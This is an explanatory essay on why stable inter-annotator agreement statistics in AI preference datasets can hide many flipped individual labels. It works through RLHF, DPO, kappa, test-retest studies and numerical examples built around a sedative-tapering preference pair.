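# Stable agreement statistics and unstable individual labels in AI alignment data

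## Labels, agreement and reward models: the terms of the question

Developers of conversational AI systems train them partly on human judgements. An annotator reads a user's request and two candidate responses, and records which response is better. An alignment dataset can contain tens of thousands of these records, and is meant to bring a model's behaviour closer to what people want. Annotators sometimes disagree, so the teams that build these datasets usually report an agreement statistic, a single number for how often two labels of the same item match across the whole dataset or a sample of it. This number does not identify which items had matching labels.

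Suppose that in one item, a user has taken a sedative every night for a year, wants to stop, cannot see a doctor this month, and asks how fast to cut the dose. Response A gives a cautious general schedule and a list of warning signs. Response B gives no schedule and urges the user to call a pharmacist or a helpline. In March an annotator prefers A, reasoning that the user will stop in any case and is safer with information. In April the team does a reannotation, labelling the same items again with the same or different annotators. The new label favours B, because unsupervised withdrawal can cause seizures. A change in an item's label between two rounds is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of items that flip. In both months the team also collects second labels and reports the same agreement, 73%, which does not reveal that the label changed.

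The flipped label may not matter. The pair is one of tens of thousands, a model trained on all of them learns mostly from the general trend, and a similar pair may have flipped the other way. The two responses may also be about equally good. But the dataset may hold only a few dozen pairs about dangerous medication, and the April labels may have shifted in the same direction on most of them. A model trained on those labels could then respond differently to the next user who asks about such medication, and the agreement statistic would not have shown the shift.

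### From a label to a behaviour

Labels usually influence a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. A reward model is trained on these pairs to score responses. Developers typically make one by taking an existing language model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward.

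The conventional reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. It gives A a probability of 0.73 at a margin of 1 and 0.95 at a margin of 3. The predictions depend only on the margin, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves them unchanged.

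Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the model already favours A by a margin of 3. A label for A then produces a loss of 0.05 and barely changes the model, whereas a label for B produces a loss of 3.05 and pushes the model strongly towards a smaller margin. Because the model fits all the pairs with one set of parameters, the effect of flipping a single label also depends on the labels for similar requests.

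Several labels can also flip at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers then split each ranking into pairs. Nine responses yield 36 pairs. If an annotator moves the top response to the bottom on a second reading, eight of those pairs flip.

In the last step of RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A flipped label therefore affects the policy only by changing the reward model's scores.

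Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the intermediary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective, whose best solution has a known form: the policy's probability for a response is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

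Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining expression can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO still has a reward margin, but it is implicit in the policy's probabilities. A flipped label therefore affects the policy directly, and its effect is stronger when the implicit margin strongly favours the response the label marks as worse.

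Current practice extends beyond these two methods. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers both Bradley-Terry reward models and generative ones, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. Lambert describes RLHF as part of a longer training sequence that also includes training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference labels matter most for questions whose answers no program can check, such as whether to give a stranger a dosing schedule.

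### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labels match. If one label comes from March and the other from April, raw agreement is one minus the flip rate, so every flip lowers it. But teams usually compute it within a single round, between two annotators who worked at about the same time, as with the 73% in the sedative example.

Some matches occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for them. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

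kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the items. Suppose two annotators mark 100 responses as safe or unsafe:

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 60 | 10 |
| First annotator: unsafe | 10 | 20 |

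The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 responses, so the observed agreement, P_o, is 0.80. Each marked 70 responses safe and 30 unsafe, so by chance they would both choose "safe" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose "unsafe" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The agreement expected by chance, P_e, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, although the value also depends on how rare one of the labels is.

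Kappa is simpler to calculate for preference pairs. If the team shuffles the order of the responses, annotators pick each side about half the time, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus one. The annotators who produced OpenAI's 2022 training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which on that assumption is a kappa of about 0.45. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 for preference evaluations, so 0.45 is normal for the field even though the annotators disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time. The range is below the 0.6 that journals have tended to require, but the paper argues that fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective tasks.

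Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of annotators, to items that some annotators skipped, and to ordered or numerical scales. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that with two annotators and unordered categories, alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the two annotators' label frequencies. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case, which is not quite right, although pi and kappa are equal when both annotators use each label equally often, as in the table above.

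### Agreement with whom

Dataset builders most often rely on inter-annotator agreement, which compares the labels that different people give the same items. Test-retest reliability, which compares one annotator's labels for the same items on two occasions, is seldom reported. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that measured it. Without it, inter-annotator agreement is harder to interpret. Two people may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them would have answered differently on another day, and a comparison between annotators mixes these two causes, as Krippendorff notes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*.

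Agreement between two whole rounds is the quantity closest to the March and April problem. Wong and colleagues built a version of kappa for it, which pairs every label an item received in one round with every label it received in the other and ignores pairs from within a round. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) offers a coarser check, which combines the labels on each item into an aggregate label, for example by majority vote or by taking the mean, and then correlates the aggregates from the two rounds. With three annotators and a majority vote, one changed label can flip the aggregate, as when two to one for A in March becomes two to one for B in April, or leave it the same, as when three votes for A become two.

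Accuracy compares labels with a trusted standard. For preferences, that standard is usually just the opinions of more expert people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that hired annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. On comparisons they had discussed, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Krippendorff warns against taking agreement after discussion at face value, because discussion raises agreement without showing that other people, working only from the written instructions, would choose the same labels.

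High agreement does not prove that labels are accurate. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators may agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. Similarly, a label that flips between March and April shows only that the procedure can produce either label, not which one is right.

### Changed labels and changed wording

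Reannotation repeats the judgement on the same two responses, word for word, though the annotators, instructions or platform may differ between rounds. Rewording tests change the text and keep the same judge. Suppose a trained reward model scores response A above response B. A researcher then rewrites A in plainer language, without altering its advice, and the model scores it below B. The reversal shows that the model is sensitive to phrasing, but no annotator's label has changed. The model could be sensitive in this way even if every annotator had been perfectly consistent. Unstable labels may contribute to that sensitivity, but a rewording test does not measure how unstable they are.

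A trained conventional reward model returns the same score for the same text, apart from small numerical differences, so it will not normally reverse its ranking of a fixed pair. A generative reward model, or any other language model used as a judge, may sample different reasoning on each run and reach a different verdict on the same pair. If developers use those verdicts as labels, the reversal is a flip in the same sense as a human annotator's.

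### The argument under test

The concern about the sedative request generalises to an argument with five premises:

1. A dataset's agreement statistic can stay the same from one round of annotation to the next while many individual labels flip.
2. Flips are common in practice, among human annotators and AI judges.
3. The flips are not all random. Some gather on particular kinds of item or go mostly one way, for example towards judging content harmless.
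4. Reward models and policies transmit some of the flips, so that training on the April labels gives a model that behaves differently from one trained on the March labels.
5. The transmitted flips include some on rare, high-stakes cases.

If all five hold, a stable agreement statistic does not guarantee that models trained on successive versions of a dataset will treat dangerous requests alike. This is true even if the newer labels are no worse than the older ones.

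Stable agreement is arithmetically compatible with many flips, but this doesn't show that any real dataset contains them. The pattern of the flips matters as well as their number, because even frequent flips might do little harm if they were random. A reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, so errors in opposite directions may largely cancel. To test whether flips affect the reward model, researchers need to train models in the same way on different labels and repeat the runs, because two runs can differ even when the data are identical. They also need separate evidence about high-stakes cases, since the flips that affect the model might all concern tone or length, where it matters little which response is preferred.

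## How agreement can hold steady while labels change

The first premise follows from probability alone. An annotator's label on a difficult item depends partly on chance, since another annotator, or the same one on another day, might have chosen differently. If each item has fixed odds of receiving either label, a second round of annotation draws every label again with the same odds. Many individual labels change between rounds, but averages over thousands of items barely move.

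### One probability per item

Let p_i be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator labels item i positive. For a preference pair, "positive" can mean preferring response A. The sedative pair might have p = 0.6, meaning six in ten annotators would choose the cautious schedule. This model goes back to Kraemer (1979), *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, which derived kappa from a population of patients, each with a fixed probability of receiving a positive diagnosis. Before then, statisticians had generally defined kappa by how it was calculated.

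Two annotators who work independently both choose "positive" with probability p × p, and both choose "negative" with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For one item, therefore:

chance that two labels match = p² + (1 − p)²

chance that two labels differ = 2p(1 − p)

If an item has probability p of receiving one of two possible labels, two independent labels for that item match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90.5% at p = 0.95 and 52% at p = 0.6. The expected agreement for a dataset is the mean of this probability over all its items.

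Suppose we compare one March label per item with one April label. If the p_i have not changed and the annotators are a fresh draw from the same pool, a March label and an April label should agree as often as two March labels do. The expected flip rate is therefore one minus the expected agreement. A team that reports 73% agreement in both months should expect about 27% of its single labels to differ between March and April.

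The agreement statistic thus gives a good estimate of how many single labels would flip, but it gives no information about which ones. Chance correction does not help. In Kraemer's model, kappa for a two-way label is

kappa = variance of the p_i / (P × (1 − P))

where P is the mean of the p_i. The formula depends only on how the probabilities are distributed across the dataset. If the sedative pair and a pair about holiday plans exchanged their probabilities, kappa would stay the same.

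### Ten thousand items, labelled twice

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, with the order of the responses shuffled. On 7,000 clear pairs, 95% of annotators would choose the more popular response. On the other 3,000 pairs, which are contested, 60% would. These proportions are invented, but the resulting agreement rate is in the range found in real preference datasets.

| | Items | Chance that two labels match | Expected flips, single labels | Expected flips, majority of three |
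|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (p = 0.95) | 7,000 | 90.5% | 665 | 101 |
| Contested (p = 0.6) | 3,000 | 52% | 1,440 | 1,369 |
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 79% | 2,105 | 1,470 |

Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.52, or about 79%. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed figure and the expected one, is about 0.4 percentage points when every item has two labels. A team that ran the exercise in March and again in April would therefore typically get between 78% and 80% both times. About 2,100 single labels would still flip, more than two thirds of them on the contested pairs.

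Many teams collect second labels only for a sample. With 500 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error rises to about 1.8 points. The statistic then varies more, and a modest real change in how people judge the items is easier to mistake for sampling error.

If all 10,000 pairs instead had p = 0.88, expected agreement would again be 79% and about 2,100 single labels would flip, but the flips would be spread evenly over the dataset. The two datasets need different remedies, because taking a majority vote of three annotators would cut the flips to about 760 in the uniform dataset but only to about 1,470 in the mixed one.

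### Why small votes barely help contested items

If each annotator chooses the more popular response with probability p, the majority of three annotators chooses it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For clear pairs, this raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.993, which makes their labels very stable. The probability for contested pairs rises only from 0.6 to 0.648, so their labels flip 46% of the time instead of 48% and account for 93% of the remaining flips.

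The difference comes from how far a label's probability is from one half. If that probability is 0.5 + d, the chance of a flip is 0.5 − 2d². Near one half, a vote of three multiplies d by about 1.5, raising it from 0.10 to 0.148 on the contested pairs. This barely lowers the flip rate, which depends on the square of d. Five votes would leave contested pairs flipping 43% of the time. A contested pair would need roughly 65 votes to become as stable as a single label on a clear one.

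AI judges show a similar pattern. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts on the same question 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took a vote of about three verdicts, and reaching 95% took eleven. The questions whose verdicts flipped most needed far more verdicts than average. If all the questions had been equally difficult, a vote of three would have reached 95%. A mixture of clear and contested questions would produce this slower improvement.

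Some teams discard the items on which annotators disagree. This leaves in contested items on which the annotators happen to match. In the example, two annotators agree on about 7,900 pairs, of which 1,560 are contested. A third annotator would contradict the agreed label on about 13% of the pairs kept.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked out a simpler version of this problem. They assumed that annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. They had seen something similar in their work on metaphor, where annotators who revisited their markings after four to eight weeks retracted some of them. If the assumption holds and easy and hard items have the same mix of labels, kappa approximates the share of easy items. A kappa of 0.8, which many researchers would accept as proof of a good dataset, then means that about 20%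 of the items are hard.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also calculated how many agreements could be due to chance. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, up to 125 of those agreements, or nearly 14%, could be guesses that happened to match, at 95% confidence. Requiring a third annotator to agree would leave about 850 items and lower the limit to 7.7%. Conversely, a dataset with a kappa of only about 0.64 can contain many reliable labels. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, no more than about 5% of the 660 are likely to be matching guesses. They concluded that high overall agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding reliable labels within a dataset.

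The coin-toss model is cruder than one that gives each item its own probability, since real items vary in difficulty and annotators make mistakes on easy ones too. But both models imply that an item's label could change in another round of labeling, even if the agreement statistic is stable or two of the item's labels match.

### Reliability of the labels that teams actually use

If a team trains on majority votes, agreement between single annotators understates how repeatable its labels are. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) proposed also reporting k-rater reliability, the chance-corrected agreement between two rounds of aggregate labels, each built from k annotators. It is calculated in the same way as ordinary agreement, using aggregate labels instead of single ones.

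Two repetitions of WordSim-353, a benchmark in which people rate how similar two words are, each collected 13 ratings for each of the 353 word pairs. Krippendorff's alpha between the rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the means of 13 ratings. A dataset can therefore look poor when judged by single ratings and still yield highly repeatable averages.

For averages, teams can predict the gain without a second round by using the Spearman-Brown formula:

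reliability of a mean of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single rating. Wong and Paritosh found that the formula tracked their repeated measurements closely even when they estimated r from only two ratings per word pair. They knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes on two-way labels, which is the form that most preference labels take. A team that uses votes has to repeat the annotation or simulate a repetition by resampling the ratings it already has, which works best with about 20 or more ratings per item.

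In the 10,000-pair example, reliability depends on how the team combines the labels. Kappa is 0.58 for single labels and 0.71 for majority votes of three. If the team instead kept the share of annotators who chose each response, the Spearman-Brown formula would give a reliability of 0.80. A majority vote discards the difference between a unanimous result and a two-to-one vote, which helps identify contested items.

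K-rater reliability describes the right labels, but it is an average over the dataset. The 0.71 in the example combines clear pairs that flip 1.4% of the time with contested pairs that flip 46%.

### Agreeing with oneself and with others

So far p has been the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a pool chooses response A. If p = 0.6, every annotator might lean slightly towards A, or 60% of them might always choose A and the rest always choose B. The difference matters when the same people relabel the data, because those with firm opinions will give the same labels again.

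Suppose annotator a prefers response A with probability p_a, and annotator b does so with probability p_b. If each labels the item twice, and the draws are independent, then:

a's self-agreement = p_a² + (1 − p_a)²

b's self-agreement = p_b² + (1 − p_b)²

agreement between a and b = p_a p_b + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b)

The average of two people's self-agreement rates minus the rate at which they agree with each other is (p_a − p_b)². A square cannot be negative, so on average people agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. If p_a is 0.9 and p_b is 0.4 on the sedative pair, the two people agree with themselves 82% and 52% of the time, an average of 67%, and with each other 42% of the time. The difference is 25 percentage points, which equals 0.5².

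The inequality holds for the average but can fail for one person, because an indecisive annotator can match a consistent colleague's labels more often than their own earlier ones. If p_a is 0.95 and p_b is 0.6, b agrees with b's own earlier label 52% of the time and with a's label 59% of the time.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a general version for preference pairs. They compared how often different annotators disagree on a pair with how often one annotator's repeated labels for that pair disagree. The gap between these rates measures persistent disagreement, the part that comes from people holding different stable views. In the notation used here, the gap equals twice the variance of the annotators' individual probabilities.

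Suppose half of the annotators choose A and half choose B. They may all be undecided, they may be split into two firm camps, or they may all consider the responses equal and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan and colleagues proved that, with one anonymous label per annotator, no statistical test can distinguish these cases better than guessing. Repeated labels from the same people would separate the firm camps, whose labels never flip, from the undecided annotators, whose labels flip half the time. Detecting annotators who consider the responses equal requires an option to abstain or declare a tie.

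A team therefore needs to know who did the reannotation before it can interpret a flip rate. With fresh annotators from the same pool, the expected flip rate is one minus the agreement between annotators. With the original annotators, the expected flip rate is usually lower, because it is one minus their average agreement with their own earlier labels. The 2,100 flips in the 10,000-pair example assume fresh annotators. The original annotators would produce fewer flips if some of the disagreement came from firm opinions.

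### Memory, drift and a shared change of standard

These results assume that labels are independent draws and that the probabilities stay fixed. Real annotation can violate both assumptions.

An annotator who recognises the sedative question in April may repeat the March answer from memory, which inflates self-agreement. Drift lowers self-agreement, because annotators may become tired, stricter or better informed between the rounds. Enough drift can push measured self-agreement below agreement between colleagues, which the inequality rules out when probabilities are fixed. If a study finds that pattern, either it is due to sampling error or one of the assumptions has failed.

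When a whole team changes its standard, the agreement statistic can stay the same. Suppose that between March and April the team receives new instructions to prefer a referral over a dosing schedule. On 500 of the 7,000 clear pairs, the probability that an annotator chooses the response most annotators used to prefer falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Annotators still match one another on 90.5% of those pairs, because they now prefer the other response as strongly as they preferred the first. Overall agreement in April is again 79%.

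The number of flips does change. By the same algebra as for two annotators, an item's chance of flipping between rounds is

average disagreement within the two rounds + (p_March − p_April)²

The second term is 0.9² = 0.81 for each of the 500 reversed pairs, which adds 405 flips to the 2,105 that chance alone would cause. Comparing agreement in March with agreement in April would not reveal these extra flips, so the team has to compare the March and April labels directly.

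Wong and colleagues' cross-replication reliability makes this comparison with a correction for chance. If two rounds draw on the same probabilities, the score between rounds equals the ordinary kappa within each round. In the example, kappa is 0.58 in both months, but the new instructions lower the score between the months to 0.50. Their normalised version divides the score between rounds by the geometric mean of the two scores within rounds. It would be about 0.86 here, and 1 if the standard had not changed.

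Normalising the score is useful because even a perfect repetition of noisy data gets a low raw score. A normalised score of 1 means that the two rounds drew on the same probabilities, but chance would still have changed about 2,100 individual labels. Because the score is an average over the dataset, a change confined to a rare topic could easily go unnoticed. If the new instructions had reversed only 50 pairs, the score would have fallen by about 0.01.

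*Collect, Measure, Repeat* examined datasets that show both stability and change. In one task, 15 annotators per item judged whether concepts such as people and places were relevant to short news videos. The task ran three times, at least three months apart, and alpha was similar each time (0.43, 0.40 and 0.44). Agreement between rounds was close to agreement within them. The share of annotators who marked each concept as relevant correlated at about 0.90 from one round to another, so the chance of a given concept being marked relevant had apparently stayed much the same. If the two labels were equally common, an alpha near 0.4 would correspond to about 30% of individual labels flipping between rounds.

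Agreement was less steady in a task that asked people to classify complaints in 20 product reviews. Alpha ranged from 0.20 to 0.41 over five weekly rounds, each with new annotators, even though each review received at least 68 labels per round. A spread that wide suggests that the groups of annotators differed by more than chance. Agreement should stay steady when label probabilities are fixed, which is not always true of real annotation teams.

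Pools of annotators can also be consistent internally and still disagree with each other. Wong and colleagues published about four million judgements of facial expressions and compared annotators from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. According to the summary in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, annotators labelled only a few emotions, including love and sadness, consistently both within and between cities. If a team moved its annotation from one consistent pool to another with different views, it could report good agreement both times and end up with very different labels.

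### Converting flips into label noise

Experiments on reward models usually state how many labels are wrong, whereas reannotation yields a flip rate. The two are easy to confuse. The label noise rate, e, is the share of labels that differ from the answer most annotators would give. A two-way label flips when exactly one of its two draws departs from that answer, so if all items are equally difficult,

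flip rate = 2e(1 − e)

and, solving for the noise rate,

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × flip rate)) / 2

A flip rate of 25% then implies about 15% noise, and a flip rate of 32% implies 20%. The annotators of OpenAI's 2022 training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies about 16% noise if read as a flip rate of 27.4%. The noise rate is lower than the flip rate because noise in either of the two rounds can cause a flip. Reversing 25% of clean labels to simulate a 25% flip rate would therefore add too much noise under this model.

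This conversion is rough because items are not equally difficult. In the 10,000-pair example, the formula turns the 21% flip rate into 12% noise, but the actual noise rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%. The formula underestimates noise whenever difficulty is mixed, because contested items supply many unusual labels while their flip rate can never exceed 50%. In the extreme case, half of the items are certain and the other half are almost coin tosses, and the flip rate and the noise rate are both about 25%. A measured flip rate of 25% therefore implies a noise rate between 15% and 25%, depending on how difficulty is distributed.

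A single noise rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes random flips as a simplifying assumption that researchers adopt because they don't understand the real causes of annotation errors well. The paper treats labelling as a measurement that depends on the item, the annotator and the context. Two datasets with 15% noise can therefore have errors concentrated in different items, annotators or contexts, and the conversion formula cannot recover that difference.

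The choice of standard also affects what counts as noise. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares each label with the annotator's own primary label, the one they would give most often if they judged the item repeatedly. It uses questions that annotators answered more than once to estimate the probability that a label departs from the primary label, called p_flip. Because p_flip measures departures from the primary label rather than changes between attempts, a p_flip of 15% on every item means that about 25% of an annotator's labels will change between two independent attempts. In the sedative example, an annotator who always prefers the referral when most prefer the schedule has a p_flip of zero on that pair, although all of their labels on it would count as noise if the standard were the majority label.

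## What happens when the same people or models judge again

The second premise is that flips are common in practice. Testing it requires asking the same people or models to judge the same items again. Agreement between different annotators cannot replace this test when the original annotators return.

Few teams measure whether annotators give the same item the same label twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched for papers with a test-retest measure and found 56, more than half of them about machine translation. Fifteen gave too little detail to work out the time between the two labels. In most of the others, annotators saw the repeated items in the same session, when they could easily remember their first answers. In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. Very few had measured test-retest reliability, and one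 said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

The field has no accepted rule for how long to wait before asking annotators to judge the same items again. Two of the 56 papers varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, annotators became less consistent as the gap grew.

### How often people change their own labels

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest, with two rounds held two weeks apart. Thirty crowdworkers in the United States began it, and 16 finished both rounds. They labelled 50 items for each of four tasks. In the two social tasks, they decided whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two tasks were linguistic. In textual entailment, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether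 an expression refers to something, as "it" does in "it bit me" but not in "it is raining".

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with one's own earlier label | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
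| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Across the four tasks, two people gave different labels to 33.3% of items, and one person judging the same items again changed their own label on 25.8%. If each person's odds of choosing each label stay fixed, the 25.8% measures inconsistency within people, and the remaining 7.5 points measure stable differences of opinion between them. Inconsistency within people would then account for about 77% of the disagreement between annotators. A team that knew only the 66.7% agreement rate might have mistaken this inconsistency for conflicting views.

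Stable differences between annotators still accounted for 6.1 percentage points on offensive language, a task with two labels. The square root of 0.061 is about 0.25, so two annotators' chances of calling the same item offensive typically differed by about 25 percentage points.

The inconsistency was spread across all 16 people rather than caused by a few careless ones. Their self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Each person labelled 200 items twice, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone was equally consistent.

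The researchers deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these figures do not estimate the flip rate of an ordinary dataset, because labels on clear items would have flipped less often. The selection also helps explain why agreement corrected for chance (kappa) looks so poor, averaging 0.04 between people and 0.23 within the same person. Kappa depends on how much label probabilities vary from item to item, and they vary little among contested items. The estimate of 77% could also be too low because of memory or too high because of drift.

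The researchers hoped that retests would also explain individual disagreements. If people disagree with each other but each give the same answer again, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. Two postdoctoral researchers read the items and classed them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classes did not predict either kind of agreement. Their agreement with each other was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Small numbers may be part of the problem, since the self-agreement figure for each item rests on 16 people and has a standard error of about 11 points.

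An earlier experiment on hate speech gave a similar result. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had people relabel texts under different language conditions, in English and German, because people can find offensive phrases milder in a second language. The researchers expected stability to fall in the different-language condition, but it did not. Still, average self-agreement was only 74.5%, over a similar interval and on the same recruitment platform as the later study.

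### Retesting preferences between AI responses

Judging offensive texts or ambiguous pronouns is quite different from choosing between two answers about a sedative. Retests of preferences between AI responses are rarer still, although the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets contain some repeated ratings. The most direct evidence comes from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). For questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, participants compared an AI response that used stored facts about them with one that did not. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

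When people judged the same comparisons again, they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 (68.0%). They favoured it again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The sample is small, so these percentages could be well off. The 95% confidence interval is 57% to 77% for all comparisons, 60% to 84% for strong preferences and 41% to 74% for slight ones. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with an interval of about −7 to +37, so the data are compatible with no difference. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent when they came from only ten people. If whether a person repeats one choice correlates at just 0.1 with whether they repeat another, the overall interval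 widens to roughly 54% to 82%.

Some of the 24 choices that people did not repeat may not be flips. Participants could again answer "about the same" in the second session, and the published figures count a switch to that answer as a failure to repeat. In the main study, people gave that answer in 148 of 821 judgements. If they did so equally often in the retest, it would account for about 13 of the 24 cases, leaving about 11 flips. The flip rate would then be about 14%, compared with 32% if all 24 were flips.

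The researchers responded by developing and testing their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but by their own figures people would still fail to repeat about a quarter of the strong preferences. It also removes most of the pairs in which the two responses are close.

A larger study gives weaker evidence about retesting but uses a standard alignment dataset. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had each item judged by two of their 33 graduate students. Each student judged their items in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither. The researchers then converted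 the ratings into preferences by checking which response had scored higher.

Students agreed with each other almost equally in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.38 for the converted ratings and 0.40 for the direct choices. But each student's two preferences for the same item matched exactly only 60% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the student had no preference in one of the formats. In 12% of cases, the student favoured opposite responses in the two formats.

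Many preference datasets have no "neither" option. If students without a preference had instead chosen at random, about half of the 28% of cases with one neutral answer would have become flips. Adding the outright reversals gives a flip rate of at least 26%. Some of those flips would reflect the change of format, since rating a response alone is a different task from comparing it with another. Even so, the experiment shows the first premise holding in real alignment data, because agreement stayed almost constant between the two rounds although many individual labels changed.

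Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared the ambiguous items in the two formats, meaning those on which the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The two sets overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item, but chance could also produce a low overlap. With only two labels per item, chance largely determines which contested items show a disagreement. In the example of 10,000 pairs, two annotators disagree on about 2,105 pairs in March. Only about 754 of those, or 36%, would produce a disagreement again in April, even with the same pairs and the same task.

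### When annotators agree with each other more than with themselves

If people's tendencies are fixed, they should agree with themselves at least as often, on average, as they agree with each other. One dataset appears to break this rule. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three annotators rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of the annotators rated 250 of the texts again. Their new ratings correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first ratings.

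A similar rule applies to numerical ratings: the correlation between two people's ratings cannot exceed the geometric mean of each person's correlation with their own repeat ratings. Here that limit is √(0.579 × 0.419), or about 0.49. The observed correlation of 0.678 is well above it, so at least one of the rule's assumptions must have failed.

The assumption that both rounds are random draws failed most clearly. The researchers chose 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's first rating was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, so the first ratings of these texts were unusually likely to include a stray one.

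Suppose two annotators each have a 90% chance of choosing response A over response B. In March, one chooses A and the other chooses B. A team selects this pair of responses because the annotators disagreed on it, and asks both again in April. They now have an 82% chance of agreeing with each other, as they would on any such pair. But the one who chose A in March has a 90% chance of repeating that label, while the one who chose B has only a 10% chance. Their average self-agreement is therefore 50%, far below their agreement with each other, even though neither annotator's chance of choosing A has changed.

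The crowdworker retest by Abercrombie and colleagues avoids this problem. They also picked contested items, but they used earlier annotators' labels to choose them, so neither round of the new annotators' labels affected the selection.

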